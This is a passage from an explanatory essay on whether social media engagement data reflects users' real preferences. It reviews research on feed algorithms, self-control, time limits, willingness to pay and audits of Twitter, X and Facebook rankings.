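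The evidence on following is weaker than the evidence on opinions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 3.7-point difference runs from 0.5 to 7.0 points, and the study covers one platform in one period. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't observe, which could explain some of the contrast between switching on and switching off. That doesn't undermine the comparison within the chronological group, because the researchers randomized it.

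A follow still partly reflects what the person likes. Users decided whether to press the button, and most of those who saw the algorithmic feed did not follow a conservative account. But a follow also depends on which accounts the algorithm introduced, so treating it purely as the person's choice overstates their contribution.

### Directed information

Ordinary mutual information can't separate these influences, because I(A;E) equals I(E;A). A measure called *directed information*, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, takes the order of events into account. At each step t the feed shows an item Eₜ, and then the person takes an action Aₜ. Write Aᵗ for the first t actions and Eᵗ for the first t items. The two flows are

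person to feed: Σ I(Aᵗ⁻¹; Eₜ | Eᵗ⁻¹)

feed to person: Σ I(Eᵗ; Aₜ | Aᵗ⁻¹)

The flow from person to feed measures how much the person's earlier actions help predict the next item, beyond what the earlier items predict. The flow from feed to person measures how much the items help predict the person's next action, beyond what the person's past actions predict. The two flows add up to the mutual information between the complete sequences.

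Two extreme cases show the difference. In the first, a coin toss decides whether each of 200 clips in a feed is about cooking or quarrels, and the viewer watches whatever appears. The logs of topics shown and topics watched match perfectly, so they share 200 bits of mutual information, all of it flowing from feed to person. In the second, the viewer picks each next topic unpredictably, and the feed shows it. The sequences share 199 bits, because the first clip comes before any request, and all 199 flow from person to feed. A total that ignored the order of events would be almost the same for both viewers.

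The information that flows from the person to the feed is at most the sum of the entropies of the person's actions, each conditioned on everything that came before it. If the feed in our example responds only to whether the viewer stays for five seconds, the viewer can send it at most 176 bits in the hour, however large the log is.

Directed information is hard to estimate from real logs because the number of possible histories grows enormously with their length. A cause outside the log can also mislead the analyst. On election night, people search for politics and platforms promote it, so one may appear to drive the other. Randomizing what people see helps isolate the feed's effect on them. Measuring the flow from person to feed would ideally require randomizing what people do, which is much harder. Even a reliable estimate of that flow would show only that the feed responds to behavior,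 which may not match what people want.

### Clicks as messages to the algorithm

Some users know that the platform tracks their behavior and choose their clicks to influence what it shows them. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They found people who skipped posts quickly to see fewer like them, or clicked on posts to get more. These users meant their actions as instructions, even though the actions looked ordinary in the platform's data. Li and colleagues call this *intentional implicit feedback*.

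Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. They analyzed data from 657 people, who listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip each song. The player drew songs at random from the same pool for everyone, so nobody's behavior affected the music. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no such information.

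Participants who were told about likes and dislikes gave 11.7 of them on average, compared with 6.4 for those who were told about listening time. The researchers also told half of all participants at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end. This half gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped more songs within the first five seconds.

Participants who were told about listening time, but not about likes or dislikes, gave fewer likes and dislikes than those who received no such information. A desire to please the researchers therefore doesn't explain the results well. It seems that people already assumed likes matter and used them less once they thought otherwise.

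In a survey afterward, about 47 percent of participants described doing something similar on their own apps, 28 percent did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. The researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers, so the percentages are approximate. One participant had clicked "like" on a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Another clicks "like" on videos they dislike, and leaves the room while videos play, so that YouTube can't infer what they want.

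Clicks can therefore still partly express what a person wants. A click meant to train the feed reflects what the person wants to see in the future, which may be closer to a reflective preference than an impulsive tap is. But an analyst has to know what the person believes about the algorithm to interpret the click. A like for the Blink-182 song gives useful information about the person's interest in punk but a misleading impression of their interest in the song, while the YouTube user's likes are intended to be uninformative.

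Counts of likes also become harder to compare. In the music experiment, likes nearly doubled between groups because the instructions differed, even though the songs came from the same pool. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Madry (2023) argue on theoretical grounds that such behavior makes data collected under one algorithm an unreliable guide to what people would do under another. A rise in likes after a redesign could mean that people enjoy the new feed or that they are working harder to correct it.

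It is unclear how many clicks are messages of this kind. The survey counted people rather than clicks, and someone who occasionally trains a feed may scroll without thinking the rest of the time. Cen and colleagues also leave open whether these efforts get people better recommendations.

### Automated accounts

Some of the activity in a log doesn't come from people. Programs can open accounts, play videos and press like, often because someone is paying to make a song or a product look popular. Unless the platform detects these programs, it counts their actions in the same totals as people's actions.

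A small share of accounts can greatly affect those totals. If 5 percent of accounts are automated and each acts twenty times as often as a human user, they produce slightly more than half of all recorded actions. Automated accounts can also change what people see. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as posts in the chronological feed, according to Gauthier and colleagues. If a ranking system rewards likes, purchased likes can get a post shown to people, whose genuine reactions then enter the log too.

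Conditional entropy doesn't filter out automated activity. A program that clicks at random on a page of ten items scores the maximum of 3.32 bits per click, more than a person with settled tastes who usually picks the cooking video. An analyst therefore has to remove automated accounts before calculating anything, and the removal is never perfect because the programs that behave most like people are the hardest to detect.

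Software that acts on someone's instructions is harder to classify. If a person asks a program to find a cheap flight and it opens 300 pages, only the request and the final approval came from the person.

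## Choosing the standard of preference to test against

Once an analyst has set aside exposure and automated accounts, the rest of the log records what people did. To find out whether those actions reflect what people wanted, the analyst needs a standard to compare them with.

The table applies the five main candidates for this standard to our viewer, who gets through 200 short videos in an hour.

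| Standard | Example | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices themselves | Staying with a clip instead of swiping | Plentiful, and each costs the viewer time | Treats impulse and habit as preference |
| Survey answers | Rating a clip as worth the time | Can ask about approval, one clip at a time | Cost nothing to give and vary with the wording |
| Choices made in advance | Setting a daily time limit that morning | The viewer decides away from the temptation | People may plan for who they wish they were |
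| Willingness to pay | The lowest payment for giving up the app for a month | Involves real money and gives a common unit | Depends on income and on whether friends stay |
| Long-run return | Still opening the app next year | Reflects the whole experience | Slow to measure, and habit also brings people back |

The standard matters because the standards don't always agree. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan use a model to explain why users' choices can disagree with the other standards, even if the company running the platform only wants to please its users.

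### A model of two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues describe a person who views one item after another while two selves compete over when to stop. The *reflective self* thinks ahead, and in the model its welfare counts as the person's welfare. The *impulsive self* responds only to the item on the screen.

Each item has a separate value for each self. An item is worth v̄ on average to the reflective self as long as that self still wants something from the visit. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q; otherwise, further items are worth nothing to it. Every item also takes time that the person could have spent elsewhere, and that time is worth W. The impulsive self likes any given item with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's *moreishness*.

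The impulsive self is faster, so it moves first. If it likes the current item, the person goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides, and the person leaves if the reflective self has had enough. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It knows it won't fully control the visit, so it estimates the value of the whole visit, including the part it won't want, and stays away if the total is negative.

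A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the reflective self gains v̄ − W from each. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, for p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W. For anyone who opens the app, the totals are

expected items viewed: T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare: S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

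Raising either q or p makes the visit longer. But raising p always reduces welfare, while raising q increases it if items are worth more than the time they take. The platform can measure T but not S.

### Two feeds with the same engagement

Suppose two feeds each hold a viewer for an average of 200 clips, or an hour at 18 seconds a clip. In both, a clip is worth 1.5 to the viewer's reflective self while that self is still interested, and the time it takes is worth 1. Feed A has q = 0.994 and p = 0.952, and feed B has q = 0.95 and p = 0.994.

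| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Clips the reflective self wants | 180 | 20 |
| Further clips viewed on impulse | 20 | 180 |
| Engagement | 200 | 200 |
| Welfare | 180 × 0.5 − 20 = +70 | 20 × 0.5 − 180 = −170 |

One unit of welfare is the value a viewer would have gotten from spending 18 seconds elsewhere. Feed A therefore leaves its viewer better off by the equivalent of 21 minutes, and feed B leaves its viewer worse off by the equivalent of 51 minutes, although the two feeds have the same average viewing time.

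Nobody who foresaw this would open feed B. In the model, only someone who never decided to come can lose, such as a person who starts watching a clip that a friend embedded in a message. Outside the model, people could also lose by underestimating how long they will stay.

If people open the app by choice and foresee the result, using it won't leave them worse off, but a company that maximizes viewing time may push their gain down to zero. Suppose feed B began with no moreishness. The viewer would watch 20 clips and gain 10 units of welfare. As the company made the feed more moreish, visits would lengthen and the gain would shrink, reaching zero at 30 clips. If the company went any further, the viewer would quit "cold turkey". The company would see viewing time rise steadily and then suddenly lose the user.

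Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Otherwise it can fail, either because the most engaging content appeals to impulse or because it takes longer to deliver less value, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

Viewing time alone can't distinguish these cases, but surveying viewers after each visit could help. Viewers on feed B would be less satisfied the longer they had stayed, while on feed A, satisfaction would rise with length once visits were long enough. The company could also show reminders to take a break. If many people leave as soon as one appears, impulse was probably keeping them there.

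Among other simplifications, the model treats clips as interchangeable and assumes that watching today has no effect on what the person wants tomorrow. It shows that engagement and welfare can move in opposite directions, but only data on real people can show how often they do.

### Films that people rented and didn't watch

One way to look for such a conflict is to compare what people choose for later with what they choose for now. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) did this with records from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Each customer kept a ranked list of films to rent, had three at home at a time, and paid no late fees. Customers were choosing for the future when they ranked a film and for that evening when they picked one of the three discs to watch.

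The researchers paid 145 American volunteers to score films on how much they felt they should watch each one and how much they wanted to. They then used the 500 scored films that Quickflix stocked to estimate scores for its whole catalog from features such as genre and age.

4,474 customers rented 101,545 DVDs over four months in 2006. The same customer kept a film 2 percent longer for each standard deviation it was closer to the "should" end of the scale. At the extremes, the estimates imply that a customer would keep a 1942 documentary about the war in New Guinea about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

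Customers also changed their minds about the order of their films. Milkman and colleagues examined 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other. Customers returned the second film first in 13.3 percent of cases when the first was more of a "should" than the second, and in 11.3 percent when the first was more of a "want".

These effects are small, and for film rentals at least, advance and immediate choices mostly matched. Among customers with enough rentals to analyze separately, only 55 percent tended to keep "should" films longer, compared with about half expected by chance. Customers also returned most pairs of films in the order they had planned, although some had no real chance to reverse it because they had finished the first film before the second arrived.

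Customers' tendency to keep serious films longer weakened as they gained experience with the service. This suggests that they came to see the delay as a mistake, though they may have had a sensible reason for it, such as waiting for a free evening.

When two choices conflict, it is less clear which one reflects what the person prefers. Someone who adds a documentary to their watchlist may want to see it, or may only want to be the kind of person who watches documentaries. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) recall in *Recommendation and Temptation* that one of them rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later, but eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight. The wish to see the film seems to have been genuine, though the renter acted on it only when there was little else to do.

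### Limits that people set for themselves

A time limit is stronger evidence than a wish list because it restricts what the person can do later. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested such limits in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

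A randomly chosen group could set a daily limit for each app, which took effect the next day and usually could not be overridden on the spot. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 percent set ones that constrained them and kept using them to the end of the experiment. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. The average participant would forgo $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks. Their willingness to pay for a tool that only restricts them is hard to explain unless they expected to use their phones more than they wanted to.

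In a separate randomized test, the researchers paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had made people want them less, which is evidence of *habit formation*.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to both results. They estimated that people without self-control problems would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on these apps, a 31 percent reduction. This is more than twice the effect of the limits because each day's overuse also strengthens the habit. Participants underestimated their future use by about 4 percent, so unlike Kleinberg's reflective self, they could not have fully allowed for the problem when they opened an app.

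The 31 percent figure is less certain than the 22-minute figure because it relies on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how habits fade. The 22-minute figure may be high for a feature like this, since the researchers guided participants through setting limits that matched the participants' own ideal screen time. The participants were also volunteers recruited through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

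People differ widely from the average. In *Digital addiction*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They estimate the resulting loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, but note that people can overuse a service and still get substantial value from it. They also caution that short video has grown dramatically since they collected their data.

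If the 31 percent average applied to the video hour, 62 of the 200 clips would be more than the viewer wanted. The experiment can't identify which 62, because a viewer who sets a time limit expresses a preference about minutes rather than clips.

### Paying for everyone to leave

People with perfect self-control may still choose something they wish did not exist, because everyone around them is using it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) looked for this among more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They asked students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The answers could lead to real payments, and the procedure made an honest price the best strategy.

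The students first put a price on leaving on their own. They then put a price on leaving if the researchers had also offered to pay all other participating students at their college to leave. Finally, they put a price on deactivating every participating student's account at once, including their own, which the researchers said would happen if two-thirds of the students at their college signed up. The table gives the average answers among users of each app.

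| Arrangement | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| Leaving when others have been paid to leave | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave. Including students who did not use TikTok raised the average payment to $43. Users who wished the apps did not exist most often cited fear of missing out as their reason for staying.

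Economists usually measure the value of a service by the first row, which compares having TikTok with being the one person who gives it up. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that the right comparison is with a world where nobody has it. In their framework, the value of TikTok's existence to a user is the first-row figure plus the value of being left out, which here is negative:

−$24 = $55 + (−$79)

The average user would lose $79 by being left out, and TikTok's existence creates that loss. A student in this position might open the app every day, set no time limit and not regret any particular clip. Each choice would be sensible given what the others were doing, so a log of those choices would not show that the student wanted everyone to stop using TikTok.

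Some students may have doubted that a mass deactivation would happen. On average they gave it a 45 percent chance for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less. A general dislike of technology companies, or of seeing other people on their phones, could also explain the answers. To check, the researchers repeated the exercise with map apps. The value of these apps also fell when everyone would lose them, but it stayed clearly positive.

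The greater uncertainty is about who took part, since those who agreed to join the deactivation study may have been unusually ready to leave. Only 57 percent of those who began the TikTok survey and 46 percent of those who began the Instagram survey agreed. The payment also covers other people's absence, which those people may not want. It is therefore a poor standard for judging what someone wants from their own feed, but a good one for judging whether they are glad the service exists.

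### The defense of engagement data

Economists have good reasons to trust what people do over what they say. Watching a clip takes time that the viewer could have spent on something else, while people can claim to like documentaries without giving anything up. They may give the answer that sounds respectable, and a feed ranked by their answers can favor their political side.

The wording of a question matters too. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people from industry and research, covering seven major platforms. Several participants had found that users answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. Some said that nearly all answers on a five-point scale are fours and fives, partly because "worth your time" is an easy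 standard to meet. A company can also try different wordings until one supports the change it already wants to make.

Some experiments also favor engagement-based ranking. When several platforms kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for long periods, those users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to keep returning. In a 2020 experiment, switching to such a feed reduced time spent by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. On Twitter, people in a long-running chronological group saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. People in these experiments were more likely to stay with engagement-based ranking, which one might not expect if it served them badly.

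Anwar and colleagues found another point in favor of engagement by simulating users who could leave a platform for something else. When the alternatives were tempting but worth little, ranking by clicks left users better off than ranking by their ratings, because the highly rated items were too dull to keep them from leaving for something worse. For example, a cat video may be an improvement for someone who would otherwise gamble online, even if they would never endorse an hour of cat videos.

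However, this argument is about what to show people, and a company could accept it without treating each click as an endorsement. The experiments are also less conclusive than they look. The standard feeds used many signals besides predicted engagement, including measures of quality, so the results can't be attributed to engagement alone. The published figures mostly measure time spent or posts seen, which are also forms of engagement. A switch from a chronological feed to feed B could produce the same figures. The stronger argument is that people came back, but the workshop's evidence for that was mainly what participants reported from inside their companies.

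### What return visits can show

Retention is a better standard than time spent because opening an app is more likely to be a deliberate decision than staying for one more clip. Retention can also reveal harm that engagement misses at first. In two cases, stopping the analysis early would have led to the wrong conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others on most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5 percent lower after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

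But people also return for reasons other than the value they get. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, past use alone increased later use. The students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok kept returning to it. Even without habit or social pressure, a return visit is weak evidence of how much a person gains. In Kleinberg's model, a viewer returns whether a visit is worth 70 units or barely more than zero.

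Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use the timing of return visits to address part of this problem. The researchers, who work at Meta, assume that a visit can draw someone back in two ways. An enjoyable but empty visit creates a strong pull that soon fades, while a useful visit creates a pull that lasts. The rate at which a person opens the app at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − s)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − s))]

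The sum runs over the times s of all earlier visits, and μ is the rate at which the person would visit anyway. On average, an earlier visit leads directly to α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through usefulness. These numbers depend on how well the earlier visit's content suited the person's impulsive and reflective tastes, respectively. The two pulls fade at rates β₁ and β₂, and the model assumes β₁ is larger.

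Suppose the impulsive pull decays at a rate β₁ of 1 per day and the useful pull at a rate β₂ of 0.05 per day. The impulsive pull then produces 63 percent of its extra visits within a day, while the useful pull produces only 5 percent of its own. After a week, the impulsive pull has almost disappeared, while the useful one keeps 70 percent of its strength. Late returns are therefore evidence of usefulness. A program can estimate both sets of tastes by comparing what people viewed before quick returns with what they viewed before late ones.

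Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, enough data of this kind would separate the two pulls. In simulations, users gained much more from recommendations based on the lasting pull than from those based on engagement. But for these simulated users a lasting pull always meant value, and the researchers say they do not model long-term addiction. In the phone experiment, about a fifth of the payments' effect remained three to six weeks after the payments ended. If real habits fade that slowly, the method would count much of their pull as usefulness. It can probably identify clickbait that people soon tire of, but not a habit they have wanted to break for years.

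### Which standard to use

Two imperfect standards can be more informative together than either is alone, provided they are imperfect in different ways. Anwar and colleagues use this idea to separate an item's *enrichment*, u, which is its real value to the person, from its *temptation*, v. They assume that both affect what people choose and how they rate it, but that enrichment counts for more in ratings. Suppose enrichment has a weight of one quarter in choices and three quarters in ratings, and that a clip's appeal scores 7 as a choice and 3 as a rating:

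0.25u + 0.75v = 7

0.75u + 0.25v = 3

The solution is u = 1 and v = 9. The clip was worth even less to the viewer than the rating implied, because temptation had raised the rating too. In practice the weights are unknown, and the method has to estimate them from many choices and ratings. The method fails if people are no more reflective when they rate a clip than when they choose it.

The best standard depends on the decision the estimate will inform. Item-level surveys suit decisions about which clips to show, because the standard has to distinguish between clips. A limit set in advance is better for deciding how long an app should hold someone's attention. To judge whether people are glad that a service exists, analysts need something like the price people would put on everyone leaving together. Retention is a useful check on all of these, but only over months or years.

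Whatever the question, the evidence should come from outside the log being tested. Preferably, it should come from people who know the service but make their choice when they aren't using it, with something at stake. Analysts should fix the standard and any survey wording before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever gives the answer they hoped for. They should also report results under at least two standards with different weaknesses, such as a survey and a binding choice, and give the figures separately, because an average would hide any disagreement between them.

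Suppose our viewer watched 60 of the 200 clips for at least five seconds each and later rated 40 of those 60 as worth the time. That morning, the viewer had also set a limit of 20 minutes, and only 15 of the 40 fell within it. An analyst could then report 60, 40 or 15 wanted clips from the same hour. Twenty of the 60 clips held the viewer's attention but didn't seem worth the time, which a better selection might fix. Another 25 were clips the viewer liked but watched after the 20-minute limit, and no improvement in the selection would fix that.

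## Comparing engagement with what people say they want

The most direct way to test engagement data is to ask people about the items a ranking algorithm chose for them. In this kind of *audit*, a researcher records the top posts in someone's ranked feed and, at the same time, a baseline for the same person, such as the newest posts from the accounts they follow. The researcher then mixes the two sets, asks the person about each post, and compares the average answers for the two sets.

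Collecting both sets from the same person at the same time keeps differences in people's tastes and changes in the news from distorting the comparison. A chronological feed already reflects whom the person chose to follow, so a comparison with it measures only what the ranking adds. The same ranking would probably look much better compared with posts drawn at random from the whole platform.

Suppose a researcher audits our viewer's video feed by showing ten ranked clips and ten baseline clips and asking, for each one, whether the viewer wants to see clips like it. "Yes" scores 1, "indifferent" 0 and "no" −1. The viewer answers yes to six ranked clips and no to two, an average of 0.4, and yes to five baseline clips and no to two, an average of 0.3. With so few clips, chance typically shifts the difference between the averages by about 0.35, so the gap of 0.1 could easily be noise. Averaging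 over 800 similar viewers cuts the typical error to about 0.013, so an audit can detect a small gap across a population even though it reveals almost nothing about one person's feed.

### Twitter's ranked feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter, now X, with 806 American users in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting several kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes. The researchers used a browser extension to copy the first ten tweets from each participant's ranked feed, hiding the screen while it ran, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. They left out advertisements, shuffled the roughly 20 tweets, and asked participants about each one, including whether they wanted to be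 shown tweets like it.

The table gives the average difference between the ranked and chronological feeds, in standard deviations.

| Ranked feed minus chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Participant wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Participant feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

The overall preference for ranked tweets is tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations. If two bell curves are that far apart, a random draw from the higher one beats a random draw from the lower one 51.7 percent of the time. For political tweets, participants preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 55 percent. Yet people spend more time on Twitter with the ranked feed, as in the platform experiments described earlier. An analyst who relied on time spent would infer a clear preference for the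 ranked feed, although participants reported almost none for tweets in general and the opposite for political ones.

The ranked political tweets were angrier, which may be why people wanted fewer of them. Participants also felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents after reading ranked tweets. Across all tweets, the ranking led participants to report more happiness as well as more anger, sadness and anxiety.

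Likes and replies could still carry substantial information about what people want, because the audit tested a ranking based on predicted engagement, and a platform can predict badly. Even if likes reflected people's wishes perfectly, the gap between the two feeds would be small if Twitter often guessed wrong about which tweets people would like. The chronological feed was also a hard baseline to beat, because participants had picked the accounts in it.

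The participants came from an online platform for paid survey work and were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. They had to consider every tweet, including ones they would normally scroll past. The audit captured each feed at a single moment, so it can't show how the ranking had influenced whom people followed or what authors wrote.

### A feed built from the answers

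Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third feed for each participant. They ranked the same 20 or so tweets by whether the participant wanted to see more like them and kept the top ten. They had not planned this analysis in advance, unlike the main comparison. The new feed had less anger, less partisanship and more happiness than the engagement-based one. Participants wanted more of what it contained because their own answers had selected it, so the other differences between the feeds are the useful evidence.

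Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility toward the participant's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Participants didn't feel significantly better about their opponents than after reading the engagement-based feed.

A feed based on people's answers could therefore show them fewer opposing views. Those answers may still measure their preferences accurately. If people consistently say they don't want tweets from the other side, even after thinking about it, then that is their preference, whatever its effect on public debate.

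The small pool of tweets may have exaggerated the problem. People might welcome civil posts from their opponents, but the pool of 20 tweets, half of them picked by an engagement algorithm, may have contained few. Many tweets also tied because there were only three possible answers. When the researchers broke ties against hostile tweets instead of at random, the feed contained much less hostility toward the other side and no longer shifted toward the participant's own side.

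### Personal values on X

People can want to see posts that have little to do with what they care about in life. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American X users with the values those users held, using data from September and October 2024. The study used 19 basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including caring, tradition and the preservation of nature. The researchers used a language model to identify the values each post expressed, then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the user's algorithmic "For You" feed.

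They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the 19 values rank in the same order in the feed as they do for the person, −1 if the order is reversed, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.302. The values that the algorithm amplified had a slight negative correlation with people's own, at −0.150. The table shows how people's own values correlated with those in the posts they engaged with and those the algorithm amplified.

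| Values expressed in posts that | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| The user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| The user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| The algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |

When the researchers repeated the study, the figure for amplified posts was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. There is therefore good evidence of a conflict among Democrats, but the evidence among Republicans is doubtful. Participants of both parties overestimated how well the algorithm matched their values, so asking people for a general impression of their feed is a poor substitute for examining the posts.

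Published accounts of the study differ on where the users' values came from. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* describes them as values users expressed in their own posts. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), from the university institute that partly funded the work, describes a survey. The paper supports the survey account because it calls the values "self-stated", and the researchers released survey data with it. If the values had been inferred from posts, they would be another kind of revealed preference, and the study would have compared behavior with behavior.

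Stanford HAI also writes that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That doesn't fit the correlations for likes and reposts, which made up more than 90 percent of the recorded engagement. Only Democrats' replies went, on average, to posts that conflicted with their values.

Replies were 6.8 percent of engagement, but X's published ranking code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If those weights applied to the recorded actions, and reposts counted the same as likes, replies would make up about two-thirds of the weighted total. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which people argue with posts they object to, and the algorithm treats the replies as interest and shows them more such posts.

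The loop is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. The personal engagement data cover 961 actions by 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies. Replies also can't explain everything. Republicans' likes, reposts and replies all leaned toward their own values, yet in the main study the algorithm amplified posts that leaned slightly the other way. Part of the explanation may be platform-wide engagement with posts, which matched participants' values less well than their own likes and reposts did.

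Some support for the loop comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that the algorithm's reply prediction had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait". He added that X no longer favors replies in the same way and had instead raised the weight of replies to friends' posts. If so, X has since changed the formula that the 2024 correlations describe.

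The study's standard is also broad. Someone who ranks tradition last may still enjoy a post about an old bread recipe, so a mismatch in values doesn't prove that the person didn't want the post. But a more direct test supports a similar conclusion. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found no correlation between the engagement-based order of posts and the order produced when users chose which values their feeds should promote.

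### Fast and slow choices on Facebook

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, propose that the speed of an action affects how well it reflects preferences. Their argument resembles the model of two selves, but it concerns prejudice rather than self-control. People who act quickly may favor members of their own group more than they would after some thought, and an algorithm that learns from quick actions will reproduce that bias. They write the chance that someone engages with a post as

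P(engage) = logit⁻¹[u(1 − b·g)]

Here u is the post's value to the user, g is 1 if someone from another group posted it and 0 otherwise, and b is the bias, which is larger for quick actions. The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability. When u = 1, the user has a 73 percent chance of engaging with a post from their own group. With b = 0.5, the chance falls to 62 percent for a post from another group. A ranking by engagement would therefore put the second post lower, even though the user values both equally. When u is negative, the same bias raises the chance of engagement.

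To test the idea, the researchers asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of strangers' recommendations. They randomly assigned each stranger a name that suggested a race and gender. Participants with 15 minutes to choose were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants with five minutes and a fast-moving countdown clock were 3.1 points more likely to do so.

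A second experiment, with 753 white men, didn't confirm this. The men preferred their own group by 0.5 points when they were rushed and 0.8 when they were not, and neither figure was statistically significant. But in both experiments, ranking programs trained on rushed choices were more biased than those trained on unhurried ones. In the second, the program trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 places higher than others, compared with 1.9 places for the program trained on unhurried choices.

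Agan and colleagues argue that such programs average out much of the randomness in individual choices and so reveal biases too small to detect directly. But a program can also learn patterns that arose by chance in its training data, so the rankings from the second experiment are weak evidence about the people who made the choices. *Automating Automaticity: Online Lab Experiments* (Agan, 2025) describes two larger planned experiments, each with 1,600 white men, designed to detect a difference of 2.1 points between rushed and unhurried participants. The difference in the first experiment was 1.7 points, so even the larger experiments could miss an effect that small.

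The researchers also audited Facebook with 662 users in the United States, who shared their screens on video calls. The users went through the first 60 items in their feeds and rated posts by people on a scale from "can skip" to definitely wanting to see the post. Interviewers recorded each poster's apparent race. Among posts that users rated equally, the feed placed those by members of the user's own racial group 1.19 positions higher. The researchers also examined Facebook's friend suggestions for 436 of the users. They found no such difference there and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 positions.

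In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users, the feed favored the user's own group by 1.11 positions. The estimate for friend suggestions was about a fifth of a position, though the sample was too small to exclude a difference of 0.8 positions.

In a separate survey, Facebook users reported thinking more carefully about adding friends than about interacting with posts, which fits the theory. However, the two algorithms differ in many other ways, and users rated suggested friends by familiarity rather than by how much they wanted to see them. The audit is good evidence that the feed was biased compared with users' ratings, but only suggestive evidence that speed caused the bias.

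The researchers could also compare ratings with behavior for 104 American users. Members of the user's own group had written 44.7 percent of the ten posts users rated highest, 50.5 percent of the first ten in the feed, and 59.9 percent of the ten users had most recently reacted to or commented on. If treated as a measure of preference, the engagement data would overstate the preference for one's own group by 15 percentage points. Some of that gap arises because users were reacting to a feed that already favored their own group.

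### When stated preferences favor one's own group

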